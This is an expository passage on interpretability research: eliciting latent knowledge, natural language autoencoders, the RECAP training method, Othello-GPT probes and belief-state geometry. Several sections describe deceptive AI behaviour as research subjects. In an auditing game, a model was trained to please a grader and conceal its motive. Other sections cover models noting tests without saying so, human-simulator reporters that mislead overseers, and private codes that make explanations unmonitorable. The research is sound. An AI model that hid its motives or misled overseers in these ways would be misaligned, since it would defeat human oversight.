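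Data2vec also represented synonyms more similarly than unrelated groups. The training thus encouraged the network to give similar representations to inputs that look different but play the same role, much as a learner of Pseudo-German might do with [bet] and [bed].

Data2vec has no explicit rule against collapse. Korchinski and colleagues argue that it avoids collapse because the teacher's activations contain something that the student can't yet predict. At first this is information about the masked token, and later each newly learned level of hidden symbols. Since these targets vary with the sentence, a constant prediction has a higher loss than one that uses the context. Once the student has learned the last level, nothing new enters the targets, so the network might collapse late in training. Korchinski and colleagues treat the teacher's gradual updates as separate phases and assume that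 gradient descent finds any correlation strong enough to detect.

The grammar is also much tidier than that of a real language. Every sentence has the same tree shape, and every group of symbols has only one possible parent. Even pseudo-German breaks the second condition, because a final [t] can come from either /t/ or /d/.

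## Requiring that internal content be readable

A simple probe may fail to extract the content an engineer cares about from a model's activations, even when the input can be recovered from them. The engineer can then either freeze the trained model and train a separate decoder to interpret its activations, or change the model's own training so that the content stays decodable.

Only a change to the model's training constrains what the model represents. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a network trained on Pseudo-German represents the voicing of a stem's final consonant. A probe fitted after training may or may not find it, but fitting the probe doesn't change the network. If the engineer instead adds a training penalty for when a linear classifier gets the voicing wrong, the penalty acts as an inductive bias, because gradient descent adjusts the network's weights until voicing is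 easy to read.

### The question of eliciting latent knowledge

Much of the interest in readers goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical predictor that forecasts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever is happening. The predictor might represent the tampering even though its predicted video shows nothing wrong. The researchers, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wanted to train a second network, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault.

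People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two kinds of reporter that could result. A direct translator maps the predictor's variables onto human concepts. A human simulator outputs what a person would conclude from the predicted observations. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. The two give the same answer on every training case that people judged correctly.

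A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator. The predictor has already computed the diamond's location, so the translator only has to retrieve it, whereas the simulator needs a model of human reasoning. A penalty on computation might help for the same reason.

The counterexample is a predictor whose variables are very unlike human concepts. Suppose a model of human reasoning takes a million bits to describe. If the predictor has a single variable for the diamond's position, the translator might take a thousand bits, and the penalty selects the translator. But if the predictor's state describes the vault in terms of unfamiliar physics, the translator might take ten million bits, and the same penalty selects the human simulator. Penalizing computation has the same problem, since translating an unfamiliar state could take more steps than imitating a person who looks at a video.

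Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw the footage would think there was a 30% chance of a guard outside the frame. The reporter could use arbitrary digits of the predictor's state to answer "yes" in 30% of cases. Its answers would vary with the state but carry no information about the guard. If the human simulator is much simpler and faster than direct translation, so is this randomised version.

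These worst-case arguments show that a penalty could select the wrong reporter, but not how often it would do so in a real network.

Some proposals constrained the predictor instead. *ELK contest submission: route understanding through the human* would force the predictor's latent state through a question-and-answer interface in natural language. A reporter that only simulated a human would lose information the predictor needs, so the predictor's forecasts would get worse. The proposal relies on human concepts being rich enough to carry that information. The predictor and reporter might also give ordinary words private meanings, which would preserve the information without making the answers true.

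EleutherAI wrote in a later follow-up, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that there was still no surefire way to find out what trained models believe. More recent work has produced tools that can describe activations in free text, and evidence about how far to trust them.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a reader that needs no labels for what an activation means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the structure of the autoencoders described earlier, but its code is a passage of English. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, built NLAs for several of its Claude models and for open models. An NLA works as follows:

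1. The target model, whose weights stay frozen, processes a text. The researchers take the activation vector h at one position in a middle-to-late layer and rescale it to length 1.
2. The activation verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt with h inserted in place of one token's embedding. It writes an explanation z of a few short paragraphs.
3. The activation reconstructor, a copy of the target model cut off at the layer that h came from, receives only the explanation. A learned linear map with an offset turns its last activation into an estimate of h.
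4. Training reduces the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate.

The reconstructor learns through ordinary regression, and the verbalizer through reinforcement learning. The verbalizer samples several explanations and becomes more likely to write the ones that lead to better reconstructions.

This objective does not require readable text. In early runs that started directly from copies of the target model, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 of what a model might be attending to in each text. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The explanations are thus readable largely because of this initial training and the penalty.

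To measure reconstruction, they used the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the NLA) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.80 and the NLA gives 0.24, the FVE is 0.70. The summaries alone brought the NLAs to an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

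### How informative the explanations are

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations also became more informative. On five tasks where they could tell what information an activation should contain, the explanations generally became more useful during training, although some gains were small. On a classification task, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

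In another experiment, the researchers edited an explanation to change the target model's output. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the explanation included a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the addition was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, but it is evidence that the explanation captured something the model uses.

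The main practical test was an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to give answers it believed an automated grader would favour, and to conceal this. An auditing agent then had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

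Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as eliciting the model's latent knowledge. But they initialised the verbalizer from the deceptive model itself, so the verbalizer's weights also contained some knowledge of the motive. Some of the relevant information may have come from those weights rather than from the activations. This matters less for an auditor who only wants to find the motive than for someone who wants to know what a particular activation represents.

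The researchers also used NLAs to look for cases where Claude represented that it was being tested but didn't write this. Anthropic reports signs of this on 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and on less than 1% of real conversations. They could not observe what the model believed, so they checked whether this rate changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. They recommend using the rate only for comparisons, because it depends on arbitrary choices such as how many positions to sample.

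The most important caveat about NLAs is confabulation. Their explanations often make false claims about the text, such as naming a particular Korean king when the text only concerns the dynasty. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more reliable. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no comparable check for claims about the model's reasoning. The verbalizer can also infer things that the activation doesn't encode. An NLA writes around 500 tokens for each activation, so running it over a long transcript takes a lot of compute.

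### Checking explanations claim by claim

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the individual claims contribute to the reconstruction, using the NLA that Anthropic released for the open language model Qwen-2.5-7B. The paper's score, r, measures how closely the reconstruction's direction matches that of the original activation, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The released NLA scored 0.84 on ordinary web text.

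For each specific claim c, a language model changed only that claim to a false alternative. The reconstructor then processed the edited explanation, and Dingeto calculated

Δr(c) = r(original explanation) − r(explanation with c changed).

He counted a claim as grounded if the drop exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, only 2.1% of 1,517 claims were grounded. The share was 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

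Rewriting the whole explanation in different ways gave a similar picture.

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Words in random order | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The reconstruction seems to depend on the explanation's general subject and hardly at all on most of its details. For example, an explanation that names the wrong king for a text can score almost as well as one that names the right king.

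The figure of about 2% is a lower bound on how many claims reflect the activation, because the test has low sensitivity. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the test detected that topic only 28% of the time. A claim can also be true without affecting the reconstruction, so the figure doesn't mean that 98% of the claims are false. Dingeto found that linear probes recovered specific facts about a third as well as they recovered the general subject, and he concludes that most of the missing details are absent from the activation. Given the injectivity results, the safer conclusion is that these readers could not extract those details.

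The measurement also depends on changing only the claim in question. Dingeto tried another language model as an editor, but it often rewrote more than that claim, which inflated the apparent share of grounded claims about sevenfold. The editor he used for the reported results made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but the text can still describe the activation wrongly.

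Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one released NLA by using its reconstructor to compare explanations. The reconstructor ranked the correct explanation above explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent explanation that differed in one false claim, it ranked the correct one higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. Denamganaï also had to treat the verbalizer's own explanation as correct, although such explanations often contain false claims.

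His rival claims concerned only the conversation, where a reader can check the facts. He points out that the claims an overseer cares about most, such as what a model plans or intends, cannot be checked this way. For those claims, eliciting latent knowledge remains an open problem.

### Better rewards for the reader

Further training may not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common. In four NLAs released by Anthropic, more than 75% of claims were contradicted or unsupported by the source text. This measure could also count a correct claim about the model's internal processing as unsupported,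 because the judge saw only the text.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which may not increase when an explanation adds useful information. Suppose that an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and that it actually points right. Without an explanation, any guess of length 1 in one of these directions has squared distances of 0, 2, 2 and 4 from the possibilities, an average of 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down. But a guess of "right" then has squared distances of 0 and 4, which also average 2, so halving the possibilities hasn't improved the expected reward.

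Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between right and up, the word "horizontal" is now useful because it excludes up. Flow-NLA explanations were about as informative as those from ordinary training, and the share of unsupported claims was lower on all three models, falling from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma-3-12B. Most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the training runs may explain part of the improvement.

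### Private codes

Ordinary text makes it hard to tell whether a detail is missing from the activation or the verbalizer failed to state it. Dingeto therefore built an artificial setting in which he knew exactly what each activation could contain. He trained small transformers on template stories with slots for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He then took the activation between the third and fourth slots, so it could not contain the activity or the ending.

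In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's explanation placed her at a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94. Replacing "market" or "mirror" with another word lowered the score by about 0.1, so the reconstructor was using these words even though they were false. Dingeto calls such wording a private code, in which certain words have come to carry information from the verbalizer to the reconstructor regardless of their normal meaning.

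Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To check that they were private, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor without using the verbalizer's explanations. In the slots with codes, the share of words that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, but true words still affected it.

Large NLAs may have this problem to a lesser degree. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in their paraphrasing tests. Denamganaï found that a rewrite by an unrelated model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's explanation. Dingeto's own tests also suggest that the released Qwen NLA relies on the general subject instead of codes. The synthetic stories show that reconstruction training can produce codes, but not how often it does so in practice.

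### Training the model to keep content decodable

Dingeto tried to improve the released verbalizer by rewarding it for grounded claims. The reward rose mostly because the verbalizer restructured its sentences, and an independent audit found no improvement. He then turned to the target model.

One obvious approach, training the target model so that its activations lie closer to their own reconstructions, removed whatever the reconstructions had left out. Even newly fitted probes could no longer detect that content. The failure resembles collapse in joint-embedding methods.

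Matching the model to an existing probe also failed because the activations drifted as training continued. After 1,500 more steps, the old probes' accuracy was close to chance. The content was still there, and fitting a linear map with an offset on paired old and new activations restored the probes' accuracy.

Dingeto's method, RECAP, trains simple linear readers, or heads, at the same time as the target model. Its objective is to minimise

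L_LM(θ) + w × L_heads(h(θ), y).

L_LM is the usual next-token prediction loss, and θ is the model's weights. L_heads measures the heads' error in predicting the chosen content y from the activations h, and w sets how much this error counts. Training an ordinary probe changes only the probe and leaves θ fixed, but here the heads' errors also update θ, because h depends on it.

The correct values of y come from outside the model, for example from the story template, so the model can't reduce this loss by giving every story the same activation, as it could if the target were its own reconstruction. The heads also take the activations directly as input, with no intermediate text in which a code could form. Dingeto measured decodability with probes fitted afterwards, to make sure the model had not merely adapted to these heads.

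On the synthetic stories, new probes recovered the chosen content with 100% accuracy in all five runs, and next-token loss rose by only 0.001 nats (about 0.0014 bits). New NLAs that Dingeto trained on these models described the chosen content correctly almost every time, without private codes. Their descriptions still included confident claims about the activity and ending, but most were false because RECAP can't make an activation reveal something that hasn't happened yet.

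### Results on a pretrained language model

Dingeto next applied RECAP while continuing to train Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. The content he chose was mainly whether particular common words had occurred in the preceding 64 tokens. He measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a passage with the word higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance.

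| Words to keep decodable | Weight w | AUC of new probes | Added next-token loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | not applicable | 0.77–0.80 | none |
| 64 | 0.1 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 nats |
| 512 | 1.0 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 nats |

An increase of 0.010 nats means the model's typical probability for the correct next token falls by about 1%. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.015 to 0.034 nats, includes zero. For 512 words, the fall is 13% to 18%, but that run also gave the heads ten times as much weight, so the larger fall may not be due only to the number of words.

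The choice of loss also mattered. If a word occurs in 1% of passages, a head that always predicts "absent" is right 99% of the time. With 512 words and an unbalanced loss, the heads learned this shortcut. The training loss was low, but new probes found no improvement. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word is present fixed the problem.

Readable activations did not lead to equally accurate text. Dingeto trained matching NLAs on the RECAP model with 64 chosen words and on an ordinary control model.

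| Measure | Control | RECAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated words that were in the passage | 6% | 44% |
| Chosen words in the passage that the NLA stated | 7% | 29% |
| Stated words that affected the reconstruction by more than 0.02 | 48% | 78% |

The RECAP model's NLA was far more accurate, but only 44% of the words it stated were in the passage. Since 78% of its words affected the reconstruction, about a third must have affected it despite being absent from the passage. Such wording disappeared in the stories, but that result did not carry over.

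At the same recall, a probe was right about 80% of the time, compared with 44% to 63% for the NLAs that Dingeto tried. The gap remained with a larger reader, with more input tokens for the activation, and with a direct reward for true statements. In one redesigned NLA, a linear head could read the words from the verbalizer's activations just before the verbalizer began to write, but the verbalizer's text was no more accurate. The remaining errors therefore seem to arise when the verbalizer turns the content into text.

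Dingeto suggests letting the verbalizer propose claims and using a probe to check them. On the RECAP model, a probe separated true from false claims with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 on the control. The probe was still useful when an adversary edited explanations to keep their reconstruction scores high.

### The reach of the constraint

The effect of RECAP doesn't last without the heads. When Dingeto continued training on next-token prediction alone, the AUC for the chosen words fell from about 0.99 to about 0.84 within 250 steps and was close to the control's after 2,000. Applying the heads at every tenth step preserved much of the benefit. Next-token prediction alone evidently does little to keep these words easy to read.

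The effect also did not spread to words the heads had not covered. For the next 64 words by frequency, probes checked claims no better on the RECAP model than on the control.

Decodable content may also have little effect on the model's behaviour. When Dingeto replaced the relevant activations with those from another input, the model's outputs barely changed. A model could therefore satisfy the objective by keeping a readable copy of the content while computing its answers from something else. RECAP requires certain content to be present in a simple form, but it doesn't limit what else the model can represent or how abstract that can be.

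The evidence comes from small synthetic models and one small pretrained model, and many of the experiments used a single random seed. The results need to be replicated by other researchers and on much larger models. The chosen content was also easy to label. An engineer can look up whether a word occurred in the last 64 tokens, but RECAP would need the same kind of label for a hidden variable such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. If people label the tampered footage as safe, the heads will train the model to make their mistaken belief decodable.

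## Testing whether a trained model follows hidden state or surface cues

The RECAP experiments produced a model in which the information a probe could read barely affected the outputs. A probe alone therefore can't show whether a model follows a hidden state or a surface cue, so researchers also use interventions and tests of extrapolation.

In a network trained on Pseudo-German, for example, an intervention could change the activations for "cat, plural" until a probe classifies the stem's final consonant as voiceless. If the network then produces [beta] instead of [beda], the network uses the information that the probe detects, at least for this task.

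An extrapolation test continues the network's training on a small new data set (fine-tuning). The new data might label "cat" 1 and "dog" 0. If the network then labels "turtle" and "plane" 1 and "soup" 0, it generalises by the hidden voicing. A network that relied on the vowel would label "turtle" 0, because [lop] ("turtle") has the same vowel as [mot] ("dog").

### Reading and changing an Othello board

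Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Someone who sees only a list of moves has to work out the current colour of each disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million parameters, to continue lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token, and the network received neither the rules nor the board's layout. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, another from about 112,000 championship games. The network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% after training on championship games, compared with 93.29% before training. Removing all games that began with a particular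 one of the four possible opening moves from the random training set raised the error rate only to 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

The researchers then fitted probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the share of squares that the best probe got wrong.

| Training | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.7% | 25.4% |
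| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. The nonlinear probe's extra layer made little difference on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe wasn't computing the board state by itself.

The linear probe did poorly because it was trained to predict the wrong variable. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A linear probe can recover the board in these terms almost perfectly. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and it is black's turn, or if it belongs to the opponent and it is white's turn. So the colour, like the noun in Code B, depends on a combination of two facts that a linear probe can't compute from the facts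 themselves. When a probe fails, the reason may be only that the researcher has described the state differently from how the network represents it.

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues ran gradient descent on the activations x instead of the weights:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x.

L is the probe's error relative to a board that differs from the real one in a single square, for example with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one, and α is the step size. Later layers also use information from earlier positions in the move list, which still encode the old board, so the researchers repeated the edit to the activations in each later layer. The predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board. Using the linear representation of the board, Nanda and colleagues got this effect with a simple linear change to the activations.

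Later studies found representations of the Othello board in other networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the board state is linearly readable even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and more clearly in deeper ones. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar board features (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

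### A board computed from many small rules

An intervention can show that a network uses an internal representation of the board, but not how the network computes it. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that Othello-GPT seems to rely on many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, one rule might be that B4 changes colour when a player moves at A4, if B4 holds an opponent's disc and C4 holds one of the player's own. They could not rule out that the network also contains a single general procedure.

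Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) summarise the later evidence in *From States to Dynamics*. In one circuit, an early-layer neuron activates after a move that traps discs, and this changes the colours in the network's board representation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fits a decision tree to each neuron to describe logically which positions activate it. The neurons that detect trapped discs are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

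These findings are compatible with the probe and intervention results. Enough local rules could compute the whole board correctly, and a network that processes every square in parallel may need separate copies of the same rule for different squares. But the rules can have gaps, and the network would make mistakes in positions that no rule covers.

The network trained on championship games seems to have more of these gaps. Cao and colleagues cite earlier tests by Vafa and colleagues, in which this network predicted a move after one sequence but not after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. The two networks had the same architecture, so the difference must come from the training data, since the championship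 dataset was smaller and less varied.

Even the network trained on random games gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues found that the total is low early in the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. The error rate of 0.01% is lower because it counts only the cases where the network's top choice is illegal.

Linear probes on the activations could separate legal moves from illegal ones, and could distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves out of turn. A second detector, which needed no labelled examples of illegal moves, compared how far the activations moved from one turn to the next with the usual distance at that stage of a game. The activations tended to move less than usual after an illegal move. The detector's AUC was about 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, so it missed many violations. The link between the activations and illegal moves is so far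 only a correlation, because the researchers did not alter the activations to see whether illegal moves would follow.

### When the data leave the state uncertain

A list of Othello moves determines the board. In many other processes, observations leave the hidden state uncertain, so an ideal observer keeps a probability for each possible state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

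Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that repeats three steps: it emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. The hidden state is the step that comes next. If η is the row of current probabilities and the next token is x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The entry in row i and column j of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

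Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees a 1. It could be the fixed 1, with probability 1/3 × 1, or the random bit, with probability 1/3 × 1/2. The first is twice as likely, so the observer assigns probability 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0.

| Seen so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance that the next token is 0 |
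| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows have the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. The sequence 0, 1 and then any bit is always followed by 0, while 1, 0, 0 is always followed by 1.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on processes like this and used linear regression to look for the belief states in the activations. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They found a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional activations in which the points formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input.

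In Mess3, however, the belief state and the next-token probabilities determine each other through a linear map, so a linear probe can't distinguish which of the two the network represents. They can be distinguished in a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

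This second geometry appeared only in the combined activations of all layers. It was largely absent from the last layer, so a probe of that layer alone would have missed it. When two belief states lead to the same prediction, the output doesn't depend on the difference between them, so the distinction can disappear just before the output.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this work to two agents that respond to each other's outputs. It proves that if the beliefs about the agents start independent, they stay independent as they are updated. For two agents with three hidden states each, a network can then store two sets of three probabilities instead of one set of nine. Transformers trained on such processes developed separate linear representations for the two agents.

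*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary language models also track belief states. Six open models, the largest with nine billion parameters, were given sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden processes, 30 of them designed for the study. The models had to infer each process from the sequence, without further training. Late in the sequence, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

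For two of the four families of processes, the activations revealed more about the belief state than the true next-token probabilities do. Interventions supported the probe results. When the researchers replaced the belief state at the last ten positions, the model's predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief state. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect.

In most cases, the models' predictions were only about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses just the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues found that the activations often contained better predictions than the models' final output. The probes also worked surprisingly well on control sequences without longer-range structure, so part of the high R² comes from recent letters alone. The researchers had also selected processes that the models could predict well. Changing a belief state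 usually changes the next-token probabilities too, so the interventions don't show whether the models use the rest of the belief state for later predictions.

### How a model extrapolates from small data sets

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests how a model extrapolates rather than probing its activations, because many different states may be decodable from them. A researcher proposes a state φ(x) for every input x and creates many small data sets in which the label depends only on the state. The researcher then fine-tunes the model separately on each data set D and records its predictions m_D(x) for other inputs.

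For labels of 0 or 1 and a finite number of states, the inductive bias toward respecting state is

R-IB = E[1(m_D(Xᵢ) = m_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) = φ(Xⱼ)].

The indicator 1(…) is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over data sets and pairs of inputs. R-IB is therefore the rate of agreement for inputs in the same state. The inductive bias toward distinguishing state is

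D-IB = 1 − E[1(m_D(Xᵢ) = m_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) ≠ φ(Xⱼ)],

which is the rate of disagreement for inputs in different states. A low R-IB means that the model splits states, and a low D-IB means that it merges them.

In the simplified Connect-4 game, for example, the order of moves doesn't affect the position. Each input names two columns in the order played, so 3–5 and 5–3 lead to one state, and 1–2 and 2–1 lead to another. Each data set gives labels for 3–5 and 2–1. One learner extrapolates by position, while another uses a surface cue, whether the column numbers go up or down.

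| Labels for 3–5 and 2–1 | Position learner on 5–3 and 1–2 | Order learner on 5–3 and 1–2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Both learners fit the labels they were given. Over all pairs of the four inputs, the position learner's predictions always agree within a state, so its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is 0.5, the best possible value here, because two different states receive the same random label half the time. The order learner gives two inputs in the same state the same prediction only half the time, so its R-IB is 0.5. Its predictions for inputs in different states agree three quarters of the time, so its D-IB is 0.25. A learner that always predicts 0 would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, so both measures are needed. The published scores use a different scale, on which 1 is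 perfect and 0 is uninformative for both measures.

Counting exact matches doesn't work for states and labels that vary continuously, such as the position of a planet. The paper then measures how well the predictions for one input can be worked out from those for another:

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −min over h of E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(xᵢ)), m_D(xⱼ))],

where ℓ is an error measure and h is a function from a permitted family. The researchers compare the result with that of an oracle, a model that receives the true state and fits a permitted function of it to the same data. They sort pairs of inputs by the oracle's value of I and average the tested model's values within each group. If the two agree, the points in a plot lie on the diagonal.

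For orbits, h leaves the prediction unchanged and ℓ is the squared difference. Suppose the oracle's predictions for two nearly identical solar systems have an average squared difference of 0.1. A model that extrapolates from the same state as the oracle should also give a value near 0.1. If the model's value is 2, it separates two states for which the oracle's predictions are almost the same.

### Orbits and the law of gravitation

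The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets, using 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). On new solar systems, the model's R² was above 0.9999.

They then fine-tuned it on 100 data sets of 100 examples each. The labels were linear functions of a planet's Newtonian state (its relative position, relative velocity and the two masses). The model extrapolated very differently from the oracle, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

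In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force. For the planets of our solar system, it received 1% of the true force vectors and predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits, to summarise its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For five random samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, including

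F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

The same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it used predictions from an oracle with access to the true state, so the task was solvable with the right state. The particular formulas mean little, however, because a search limited to a few operations will return something odd if the predictions don't follow any simple law, and a different sample will probably give a different formula.

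### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

The other experiments compared five architectures on two kinds of discrete state. In the lattice task, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions, and the model sees only the moves. In the Othello task, the state is the board. After training to predict the next token, every model's top choice was legal 100% of the time on the lattice and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. The table shows their scores after fine-tuning on 100 examples, with five positions in the lattice task.

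| Model | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

The RNN is a basic recurrent network, and the Mamba models also carry a memory from step to step. Lattice scores were higher with fewer positions. The transformer did worse than the other architectures throughout the lattice experiments.

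*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes the Othello results as worse than the lattice results, but only D-IB was consistently worse. Four of the five models had a higher R-IB in Othello. Training on the game barely changed the transformer's R-IB, which was 0.708 without it. It lowered the transformer's D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624, which means the trained transformer treated more distinct boards as the same than the untrained one did.

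To see which boards the models treated as the same, the researchers fine-tuned them to reproduce the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but their legal moves frequently matched those of the real board. The researchers then calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 on pairs with different ones. All five models scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves in both tasks. On a line of five positions, for instance, the three middle positions allow the same moves, and the models distinguished them from each other less well than from the ends.

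The models thus tend to group inputs by what may come next. This grouping is more abstract than the list of moves because it merges many different games, but it omits parts of the board that matter later. The last layer of Shai and colleagues' network lost similar distinctions, although its other layers kept them. If the same is true of Othello models, it would help explain why probes can find a complete board in a model that makes little use of it when fine-tuned on a few examples.

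### Objections to the extrapolation test

The inductive bias probe measures behaviour after fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. A poor score could mean that the model lacks the state, or that a short round of fine-tuning did not use it. The scores also depend on the amount of data. For the Othello transformer, R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578 and D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853 as the number of examples grew from 10 to 500. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than as absolute measures.

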